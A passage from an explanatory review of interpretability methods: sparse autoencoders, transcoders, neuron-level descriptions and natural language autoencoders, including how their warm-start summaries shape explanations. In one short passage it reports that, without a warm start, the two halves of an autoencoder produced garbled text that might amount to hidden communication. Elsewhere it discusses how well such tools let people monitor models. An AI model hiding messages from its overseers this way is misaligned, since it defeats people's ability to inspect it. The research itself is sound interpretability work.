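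He proposes training on squared error as usual and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so he rescales the KL term on every batch to match the squared error:

loss = ½(‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α · KL), where α = squared error / KL

The average of the two terms then has the same size as the original squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first phase still has roughly the right weight in the second. This short phase reduced the rise in prediction loss by 20% to 50%. A rise of 0.20, for example, would fall to between 0.10 and 0.16.

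In tests on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, the short phase matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 features per token. With 20 features, it did worse and hadn't fully converged. With 160 features, training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

Karvonen also tried simpler corrections. A small linear layer after the SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement, but it added almost nothing to an SAE that had already had the KL phase. Even a rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, about the simplest change one can make to a large matrix, achieved more than half of the benefit. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily correctable source of error. At least some of the disproportionate damage Gurnee measured may therefore have a fairly simple cause, although Karvonen worked with different models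 and didn't repeat that test.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead fine-tunes the target model to work better with a fixed SAE. This also reduces the damage from reconstruction error with little compute, but the SAE then explains a slightly different model from the one people use.

### Whether a more accurate SAE is a more useful one

Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be no easier to understand than the original vectors. The researchers also warn against comparing the squared errors of SAEs of different sizes, since a larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier.

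The usefulness of an SAE therefore needs separate tests. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a collection of such tests, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Among other things, it measures:

- whether single features track known concepts (sparse probing);
- whether removing a few features makes a classifier stop relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender in a test about professions (spurious correlation removal);
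- whether removing a concept's features damages the classifier for that concept and leaves the others alone (targeted probe perturbation);
- whether a researcher can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without also changing the language spoken there (RAVEL).

SAEBench found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably improve scores on the practical tests. The clearest example was Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts considerably better. They use nested dictionaries, in which the first few thousand features have to reconstruct the activation on their own before later ones refine it. Google DeepMind has since used the Matryoshka objective for Gemma Scope 2, the set of SAEs that Meng and colleagues work with.

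Karvonen's KL phase gives a more controlled comparison, since the SAEs before and after it differ only by a short period of training. All of them became better at preserving the target model's predictions. L1-trained SAEs improved at sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less and often in the opposite direction, improving at spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation but getting worse on RAVEL. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several tests than those trained on squared error, although the two had similar prediction losses.

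One possible explanation for that last result, Karvonen suggests, is that end-to-end training suffers because it can't shuffle activations, so each batch contains many similar ones from the same text. But when he compared batches of 2 and 32 texts during the KL phase, he found only minor differences. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since he didn't run the comparison for full end-to-end training. He also suggests that the tests may be at fault. The features a model uses may be more entangled than the ones that score well on SAEBench, in which case an SAE could score lower because it was more faithful to the model. If so, we couldn't use reconstruction accuracy or these tests to decide which SAE to trust.

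*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using artificial data built from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This figure may not carry over to real models, because synthetic data may lack structure that helps SAEs there. But the result is hard to dismiss, because a similar failure in a real model would be much harder to notice.

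None of these scores tests the descriptions attached to the features, but Gao and colleagues tried one measure that does. They used an automated method to describe each feature as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards, and predicted the feature's strength from those patterns alone. They then passed the predicted strengths to the decoder and put the result into GPT-2, so a wrong description would damage the reconstruction, as it would in an NLA. The described features explained more of GPT-2's behavior than pairs of adjacent tokens did, though that is a weak baseline, and larger, sparser SAEs did better. The test probably understates what good English descriptions could achieve, because token patterns can't express anything as abstract as "the speaker is being sarcastic".

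Meng and colleagues instead use the decoder to produce the labels. They insert a feature's column of *D* into a language model and train the model to write the feature's description. In their default set-up, the descriptions agreed with existing labels for 56.1% of unseen features, tested only on features with high-quality labels. Those labels were based on example texts, so agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct.

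### Transcoders and error nodes

Researchers also use SAE-like dictionaries to trace how a model arrives at an answer, which requires them to handle the reconstruction error explicitly. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation.

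*Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), replaces all of a model's feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. According to Karvonen, a replacement model of this kind gives the same output as the original only about half the time, even when the behavior is fairly simple.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoders' output from the true output and add the difference back as a fixed vector. The corrected replacement then matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They use it to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its links show how much each node contributes to the next. Each fixed vector also has its own node, called an error node.

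An error node has links going out but none coming in. The graph shows how much the missing part of the reconstruction affected the answer, but not what it represents or what caused it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model scores "Austin" 3.0 higher than "Dallas", and that features account for 1.8 of this margin and error nodes for 1.2. A researcher could give a convincing explanation about Texas and state capitals using the features alone, even though 40% of the margin came from something nobody had identified.

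Karvonen notes that in earlier work on SAE circuits by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the error node was often among the most important contributors to the result. He therefore expects his KL phase to be most useful for circuit analysis. Lower error leaves less of the explanation in a node that can't be interpreted, even if the features are no clearer.

An error node makes the unexplained part of an activation visible to the researcher, but NLA explanations have no equivalent. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, and a researcher can't tell from the text which aspects of the activation are missing. The researcher could subtract the rebuilt vector from the original and measure how the difference affects the model's answer, as with an error node, but would still have no verbal description of what it represents.

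### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, argued in autumn 2026 that much of this effort is unnecessary. SAEs are meant to separate the overlapping features that the superposition hypothesis describes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, Cammarata offers what he calls a working hypothesis that the main evidence for superposition was misread. He says the field responded to apparently tangled networks by "designing increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives and usually ignoring the original". He wants researchers to return to studying the network's own neurons.

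Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had treated as an arbitrary mixture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour common to both, since it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. He believes most neurons that seem to do several jobs started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one language-model neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

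A neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values are its two "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

Readers quickly compared the 90% with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that a 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the two figures aren't directly comparable. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large change, though some of it could come from a looser definition of a single meaning.

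The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has stronger evidence because it tests the descriptions. It studies a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

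The simulation test is probably the most demanding, since distinguishing a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy. A model read the description of a neuron and predicted the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers then switched the neuron off, substituted the predicted values and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The substitution repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers estimate could be repaired.

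This is a reconstruction test that turns a written description into activation values, puts them into the model and scores the effect, much as Gao and colleagues did with their token patterns. Goodfire's objection is therefore to *training* a substitute for the network on a reconstruction loss. Tigges and colleagues want to study the model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy", and a neuron's activation is an exact part of the model, with no error node. They reintroduce error when they discard weak activations or replace values with predictions. Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is modest depends on what it represents, as converting GPT-4's loss into compute showed. Attention blocks also write to the residual stream, so even a full set of neuron descriptions wouldn't describe everything in the activations that SAEs and NLAs are usually trained on.

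SAE researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than some others were. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored Gemma Scope, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and several example neurons still look like mixtures. A commentator quoted by thezvi said Leo Gao was among the interpretability researchers who considered the essay merely "fine".

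Nanda's other concern, according to Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it activates together with a neuron for socks, and separate descriptions of the two wouldn't reveal this. The same objection applies to SAEs, because their features can also have joint effects that are missing from their labels, and a lower reconstruction error wouldn't make those effects easier to find.

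## How does a language model turn a written explanation into a vector?

An ordinary language model can do part of this job without extra training, by predicting one number at a time. OpenAI researchers tried this on single neurons in 2023. Researchers train an NLA's reconstructor to produce the whole vector at once.

### Predicting one neuron from its description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the passages that activated it most, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a new passage. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

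Most explanations scored poorly. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated the best-scoring 0.6% of explanations as predictions of when a neuron is active and found a precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations were wrong.

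The score also depends on the simulator. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. GPT-4's explanations of randomly chosen neurons scored 0.12 on average. For neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, the average was 0.23. Neurons selected for high scores tend to score somewhat lower when measured again, but the weaker simulator probably contributed to the drop too.

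Correlation ignores scale. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 0 and 8, the predictions 0, 1, 0 and 4 get a perfect score, although every nonzero value is half what it should be. This does little harm when the aim is to rank explanations, but it matters if the predictions have to replace the real activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter score from the same OpenAI project, called ablation scoring, which does replace them:

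score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's mean activation)

The change in output is a distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. A score of 0 means the explanation was no more useful than the neuron's average. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

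### Replacing a whole encoder with descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put predictions for thousands of features into a model at once. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active on any token, on one feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They kept the transcoder's decoder but replaced its encoder with Llama 3 8B, which used written explanations of the features to predict their strengths.

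For each feature, Llama read the explanation and a passage, then rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the passage's last token. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it. If Llama put half its probability on 2 and half on 4, the prediction was 3.

These raw predictions were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them with quantile normalization, which matches values by rank. The average feature is active on about 0.1% of tokens (32/32,768). For such a feature, the lowest 99.9% of Llama's predictions become 0, and the rest take on the feature's actual range of values. The researchers then kept the 32 largest strengths, ran the decoder and inserted its output into Pythia.

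Pythia's loss rose to that of a checkpoint trained on only 10% to 15% of the training data. Part of this increase came from the transcoder, which by itself raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. But setting the block's output to zero raised the loss about as much as the full procedure did. If Llama had ignored the explanations and predicted that every feature was inactive, the loss would have been only slightly higher. The same experiment with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

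Paulo and Belrose blame false positives. Even if Llama correctly identified 99% of inactive features, it would still mark more than 300 of them as active, ten times the number of features that are actually active. The rate they measured was about 80%, which corresponds to roughly 6,500 false positives per token. Normalization removes most of these but also sets many correct predictions to zero.

The researchers conclude that the explanations need more detail. The predictor could also be at fault, and an earlier experiment by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gives some evidence on this. Llama 3.1 8B was given explanations of features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and identified 42% of the active ones. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B identified only 44%, which suggests that a stronger model can't make up for missing detail in the explanations. But giving the smaller model a score for each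 explanation's reliability raised its figure to almost 60%, so some of the errors came from relying too much on bad explanations. Predicting how strongly the features were active was even harder, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real values, even for features known to be active.

The Pythia result also depended on calibration, since the rewritten model did beat the zero baseline when Paulo and Belrose normalized with the empirical distribution. They expect that calibrating on more text would have a similar effect, but testing 10,000 passages had already required 327 million predictions. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test at Goodfire was easier because it replaced one neuron at a time, and only where that neuron was strongly active, so thousands of small false positives could not add up.

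The predictor can also be trained for this task. Transluce, an interpretability lab, has released a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict a feature's activation on each token from a description. EleutherAI's fine-tuned model produced fewer false positives but also found fewer of the active features. Both models still handle one feature at a time. They also need to see the original text, because a description like "responds to city names" doesn't specify where in the text the city names appear.

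### The trained reconstructor

An NLA explanation describes one activation rather than one feature, so the reconstructor doesn't need the original text. It outputs all entries of the vector at once, without having to determine which of 32,768 features are inactive, and its training penalizes the error of the whole vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the reconstructor from a copy of the target model. To explain activations at layer *l*, they keep only the copy's first *l* layers. For an activation two-thirds of the way through a 36-layer model, the reconstructor would have 24 layers.

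The researchers place the explanation inside a fixed prompt with no chat formatting. The prompt begins with "Summary of the following text:", then gives the explanation between two tags, and ends with a tag that opens a summary. They run the truncated model on this prompt and take the layer-*l* vector at the last token. They use the last token because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so only a position after the explanation can draw on all of it. Ending with an opening summary tag probably also helps, because the text's main points have to be available at that position for the model to start summarizing.

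A learned affine map then converts this vector, *s*, into the reconstruction:

*ĥ* = *W* *s* + *c*

Here *W* is a square matrix and *c* is a vector. After training, neither changes from one explanation to the next. For activations with 4,096 entries, *W* holds about 17 million numbers, far fewer than the billions in the layers before it.

### Why a copy of the target?

The direction that represents "Korean history" in a model's residual stream depends on the details of its training run. A different language model could fully capture the explanation's meaning and still represent Korean history along an unrelated direction, or in a vector of a different length. A reconstructor built from that model would have to learn all of the target's directions from examples. A copy of the target already uses those directions, and cutting the copy at layer *l* makes its output come from the same stage of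 processing as the activation it has to match.

These directions seem to persist after small changes to the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA trained for one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE. This would be hard to explain if fine-tuning rearranged the residual stream.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that joint training was unstable when both halves of the NLA began as plain copies, mainly because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word. This is another reason to train both halves on written summaries first.

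### What the affine map corrects

A description of a text puts a model into a different state than the text itself does. In the Joseon example, the target model has just processed "Annals of the Jos" and is about to produce the rest of the name, while the reconstructor has just processed several sentences about a Korean chronicle and is about to begin a summary. Šekrst and Geld describe the two vectors as lying in different regions of the same space, with an affine map that maps one region to the other.

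As a toy example, suppose each vector has two entries, the first measuring how much the text concerns Korea and the second how close the model is to writing a summary. The original activation is (0.8, 0). After reading the explanation, the reconstructor produces (0.4, 0.9). The first entry is lower because a description of Korean history evokes Korea less strongly than the history itself, and the second is higher because the prompt includes a request for a summary. The map can double the first entry through *W* and subtract 0.9 from the second through *c*, which gives (0.8, 0). An explanation about baseball would produce (0, 0.9), which the same map would turn into (0, 0).

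The vector *c* therefore removes what all the prompts have in common, while *W* can stretch, shrink or mix directions. Both are the same for every explanation. If one explanation mentions "Joseon" as the next word and another mentions it as the topic of an earlier paragraph, the reconstructor has to produce quite different vectors, and its layers have to make that distinction before the map is applied. This is one reason to train the layers as well as the map.

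*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) avoids the mismatch by not using a reconstructor. It trains a text generator to write passages that activate a chosen direction in the target model, and scores each passage by the target's activations. According to the paper, a learned reconstructor may be subject to optimization pressure. But this method produces examples instead of explanations. To activate a direction for French text, the generator would normally have to write French, and someone would still have to work out what the passages had in common. A reconstructor can learn to turn the English phrase "a text in French" into the activation that French produces.

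### What a single vector can express

Unlike an SAE's decoder, the trained reconstructor can in principle output any vector. It can also account for how words combine, so "the user is not a doctor" need not produce a vector close to the one for "the user is a doctor". However, researchers can't split its output into contributions from each phrase, as they can with an SAE's features. To see a phrase's effect, they have to change the phrase and run the reconstructor again.

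The reconstructor also returns only one vector for each explanation, and the expected squared error is lowest when that vector is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an explanation mentions a rhyme but not the rhyming word. If half the matching activations encode a plan to write "rabbit" and half a plan to write "habit", the best reconstruction lies between the two groups. That vector might not resemble any activation the target model produces, and it wouldn't show that the explanation fit two different plans.

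### Rebuilding several layers

If the reconstructor rebuilds only one layer, the verbalizer is rewarded only for information that helps rebuild that layer. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the verbalizer may then leave out useful information from elsewhere in the model. So for their NLA whose verbalizer reads many layers, they also tried having the reconstructor rebuild layers 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8 of Qwen3-8B instead of layer 24 alone.

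They tested two ways of getting five vectors from one explanation:

- With *readout tokens*, they added four tokens to the end of the reconstructor's input. Each of the last five tokens then predicted one of the layers, always from its vector at layer 24.
- With *matching depth*, they used only the last token but read it at five points, predicting the target's layer 8 from the reconstructor's layer 8, its layer 12 from layer 12, and so on.

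With readout tokens, the model can process the explanation through all 24 layers before it predicts anything, but its late-layer vectors then have to be converted into early-layer ones. Matching depth keeps each prediction at the corresponding stage of processing, but the model then has only eight layers to process several sentences before it predicts layer 8.

Neither variant was clearly better than rebuilding layer 24 alone on Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, perhaps because the vector at layer 24 still contains much of what earlier layers added. That can't fully explain the result, because their baseline verbalizer was better at naming a concept injected at layer 12 when given the vector from layer 12 or 18 than when given the one from layer 24. The explanations, which they capped at 150 tokens, may also have had little room for details about four more layers. The result is from one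 small model, so it seems too early to conclude that multilayer targets never help.

### Reading a direction from a frozen model

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* turns text into vectors without training a reconstructor. Its method, Concept Lens, proposes phrases that an activation might represent, derives a direction for each using a component called the carrier reader, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation.

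To get a direction for "black hole", the carrier reader tells the frozen target model to remember that concept and then shows it an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." It records the model's activations on selected tokens of that sentence. Only the concept changes from one prompt to the next, so any consistent difference in these activations should come from the concept. In symbols:

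*v* = Σ *αₜ*(*hₜ* − *μₜ*)

Here *hₜ* is the activation at token *t*, *μₜ* is the background for that position, and the weights *αₜ* add up to 1. Subtracting the background removes what the France sentence contributes by itself, which is similar to the role of the constant *c* in the affine map. The researchers set the weights using single-token words, for which an existing tool, the J-lens, provides directions. The J-lens estimates how, on average, a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final-layer vectors.

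The direction belongs to the layer where the carrier reader recorded it. To use it at another layer, the method looks for a vector *u* there that would have the same effect on the final layer:

minimize ‖*J*₂*u* − *J*₁*v*‖² + λ‖*u*‖²

The matrices *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the J-lens estimates for the original and the new layer. Some directions at the new layer have almost no estimated effect on the final layer, and the solution could contain very large amounts of them without the penalty in the second term. The penalty also shrinks any real information in those directions. After the averaging and the conversion, the vector's length is no longer meaningful, so Concept Lens compares only directions.

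The researchers tested the carrier reader on 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", used the reader to derive a direction from the pieces, and looked for the closest of the 500 known directions. The closest was the original word's direction 98.0% to 99.8% of the time. Using the first piece alone or averaging the directions of both pieces found the right direction at most 66.8% of the time. Averaging also gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction, whereas the carrier reader can distinguish them because the model processes the words in order. These results support building reconstructors from the target model, since even a frozen copy can turn a written phrase into the direction the model uses for it.

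The directions also affect the model's behaviour. The researchers gave the model questions that require an unstated intermediate concept and added the direction for a different concept to its activations. The answer that fits the new concept was then among the model's ten most likely tokens in 20% to 58% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions of the same size.

For Qwen3.6-27B, calibrating the carrier reader for all 52 layers took 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor, with a J-lens already available. The researchers estimate that Oracle Lens, which trains one model to propose concepts and another to reconstruct activations, takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100 hours for a single layer.

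However, the carrier reader gives only the direction of one concept, while an NLA's reconstructor rebuilds the whole activation, so the carrier reader can't show how much of the activation a description has left out. It can also rank only the phrases that Concept Lens proposes. With the J-lens as the starting point, the proposals included the right concept for 30% to 56% of prompts, depending on the model. When the researchers added the right concept by hand, it ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases.

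## What supervised data does the reconstructor start from?

Before researchers train the two halves of an NLA together, they train each half on summaries written by another language model, in a supervised stage called the warm start. The reconstructor learns to turn a summary into an activation, and the verbalizer learns the reverse. The warm start gives the verbalizer's explanations their form and may also supply some of their content.

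### Why plain copies fail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried starting both halves as plain copies of the target model and training them only on the reconstruction error. The verbalizer, which had never received an activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense. An activation can differ greatly in length from a token embedding, and it holds information along directions that the early layers have never had to process.

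Joint training doesn't reliably fix this, because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the nonsense varies with the activation, the reconstructor can learn which nonsense goes with which activation, and the score improves. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Such text might amount to hidden communication between the two models, but the researchers treated it mainly as a practical reason to add the warm start.

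### Writing the summaries

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with texts like those in a language model's pretraining data and cut each one off at a random point. They run the target model on the part before the cut and record the activation at its last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes the same part. An activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so a summary of the whole document would describe things that the activation couldn't contain.

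The researchers don't ask Claude for an ordinary summary. They tell it that a language model has to predict what comes after the snippet, and ask for the four or five features that matter most for the prediction. Each feature gets a description of about 5 to 15 words, and the whole answer can run to 150–200 words. The last feature has to describe the very end of the text, including what the final token belongs to and what has to follow it. The prompt also lists kinds of features that Claude might look for, such as:

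- a parenthesis that still needs closing;
- a list that promised three items and has given two;
- a speaker who broke off in the middle of a sentence;
- a medical case history that has reached its assessment section.

An ordinary summary of the Joseon passage would cover the arrests and the king, but would probably not mention that the text stops in the middle of a name. Yet the unfinished name largely determines what the target model predicts next. The researchers write that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" by having Claude imagine how a hypothetical language model processes the text. They want the verbalizer to start joint training already able to write roughly the kind of text it will eventually have to produce.

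But Claude never sees the activation, so its account of the model's "thinking" is a guess based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this brings unknown biases into the explanations. They try to limit these biases by using mostly pretraining-like text, such as raw web text, instead of chats, where Claude would have to guess what an assistant with a personality is thinking. This seems sensible, but they say they didn't study it carefully.

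Bazzani and Mossing use a shorter version of the same recipe for Qwen3-8B. They take five positions from each of 100,000 documents in FineWeb, a public collection of web text, which gives 500,000 examples. For each position, they give Claude Sonnet 4.6 the preceding text and ask it for the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token. Fewer features make sense because their NLA's explanations are limited to 150 tokens, and a summary of 150–200 words usually wouldn't fit.

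Their set-up also makes the guessing problem easier to see. A much more capable model writes the summaries that are supposed to describe an 8-billion-parameter model's activations. It can pick up details in a text that the smaller model missed, and the summary will still present them as part of the smaller model's activations.

### Two losses on the same pairs

Each example is a pair consisting of an activation *h* and a summary *s*. For the reconstructor, *s* is the input and *h* is the correct answer, and the loss is the squared error:

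reconstructor loss = ‖*h* − AR(*s*)‖²

For the verbalizer, the roles are reversed, and the loss is the usual one for language models. With *n* tokens in the summary:

verbalizer loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *h*, *s*₁, …, *sₜ*₋₁)

At each position, the verbalizer takes the activation and the summary so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The position contributes a loss of 1.39 if the correct token gets a probability of 1/4, and 0.69 if it gets 1/2.

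The verbalizer and reconstructor don't depend on each other at this stage, so researchers can train them separately. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B, trains the reconstructor first and then fine-tunes a full copy of the model as the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing use a learning rate of 1e-5 for the warm start, twice the rate they use in joint training.

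Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the warm start typically brings the pair to an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Their NLA for Gemma-3-27B entered joint training at 0.38. The warm start therefore reaches about half the FVE of their finished NLAs, and during it the verbalizer receives no feedback on whether its text helps the reconstructor.

### How strongly to inject the activation

The verbalizer receives its activation in place of a token's embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 and multiply it by a constant, α, which sets the vector's length. In open models, the best α makes the vector much longer than a typical embedding.

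They haven't studied why, but they suspect that a long vector gets through the early layers with little change in direction. Each layer adds something to the residual stream. If the early layers together add a vector of length 10, an injected vector of length 10 could change direction substantially, while one of length 100 would barely turn before reaching the depth where the model's weights are suited to processing it.

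To choose α, the researchers fine-tune the verbalizer twice at each candidate value, once on the correct pairs and once on pairs with randomized labels, so that the summaries no longer belong to their activations. With randomized labels, the activation is useless, and the verbalizer can learn only what summaries look like in general. With correct labels, it can also learn what each activation has to do with its own summary. The difference between the two final losses therefore measures how much the verbalizer gets out of the vector:

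gap = loss with randomized labels − loss with correct labels

Suppose one value of α gives losses of 1.9 and 1.4, and another gives 1.9 and 1.7. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.2, so the researchers would choose the first value. A larger α can also shift the loss at the very start of training, which makes the gaps harder to compare. But the method takes little compute, and the best value was reasonably stable across models.

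The sweeps also led to a simple rule of setting α to about the 75th percentile of the target model's activation lengths at that layer. If three-quarters of the activations are shorter than 120, α is 120. A few massive activations would distort an average but hardly affect this percentile.

The verbalizer is noticeably sensitive to α, which the researchers didn't retune during joint training. They weakly recommend that future versions pass the activation through a learned affine map before injecting it, which gave slightly better results in informal tests.

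### What the summaries leave behind

Claude's summaries use short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that this style persists through joint training. The prompt also told Claude to describe the end of the text last. Explanations from the finished NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, and from Bazzani and Mossing's baseline after 500 iterations of joint training, still often end with a paragraph that starts "Final token". That paragraph may persist because it helps reconstruction, but its position and wording come from the prompt.

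Part of the reason is that joint training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting checkpoint. Bazzani and Mossing use the checkpoint from the end of the warm start, so the penalty preserves habits the verbalizer learned from the summaries.

Style is harmless, but the warm start could also teach the verbalizer to make things up. Claude's summary of the Joseon passage gives the date of the arrests as November 15, 1519. The activation at "Jos" may well contain nothing so exact. The verbalizer's loss nevertheless depends on how much probability it gives to that date, so it can't do well by leaving the date out. The best it can do is spread its probability over dates that would fit. When it later writes an explanation, it samples one of them and states it as flatly as everything else. The warm start probably explains some of the invented names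 and quotations in NLA explanations for this reason. (Other training targets would leave other habits. PastLens, for instance, trains a model to reproduce the words just before an activation.)

There is also evidence that finished NLAs still do much the same job as in the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes work by Audrey Anurin, who found that publicly released NLAs largely summarize their input. Anurin attributes much of their reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

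### What happens when only the summaries change

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, directly tested how the summaries influence NLAs. They trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, varying only the Claude-written summaries used for the warm start.

Zhang and Turner's control NLA, with ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.752 for Anthropic's version, according to the model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. They attribute the difference to using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, though Anthropic's score also comes partly from chats.

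In the simplest experiment, they added the same sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold this opinion, but an auditor who saw it in the explanations might have concluded that it does. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Within the first 100 of about 780 iterations of joint training, the sentence disappeared from all the explanations. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell the activations apart.

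To test whether a bias that runs through the whole summary is harder to remove, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to work a love of Carthage seamlessly into each description for another NLA. For example, Claude compared an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. Joint training removed this bias almost as easily. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 iterations 0.6% did. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, one of which was about Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for it.

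### Starting from false summaries

In the most revealing experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out the important features as usual, but then to write summaries that were related to those features and completely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, and that the text listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as required materials. The advertisement mentions none of them.

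Claude did almost always quote the end of the text correctly, even when it then said something false about it. In the workshop example, it correctly gave "wheat" as the final word, then claimed that the word ended a digression about Japanese pottery.

Zhang and Turner then compared this NLA with the control. They took 1,000 samples from outside the training set and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and score from 0 to 1 whether each claim was true of the text, with generous partial credit. They call a claim that is true of the text "plausible" rather than "true", because "true" could suggest that the claim correctly describes the model's computation, which nobody can check.

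| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Verbalizer's loss after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries made a large difference to the reconstructor at first, but joint training removed nearly all of it. The NLA that began with false summaries finished with almost the same reconstruction score as the control, but its rate of plausible claims was less than a tenth of the control's. The control's rate also fell by almost two-thirds while its reconstructions improved.

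The 0.61 looks too high compared with the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. Zhang and Turner seem to have measured the reconstructor on summaries that Claude wrote from the text. The lower figures probably come from the full round trip, in which the verbalizer writes the summary from the vector.

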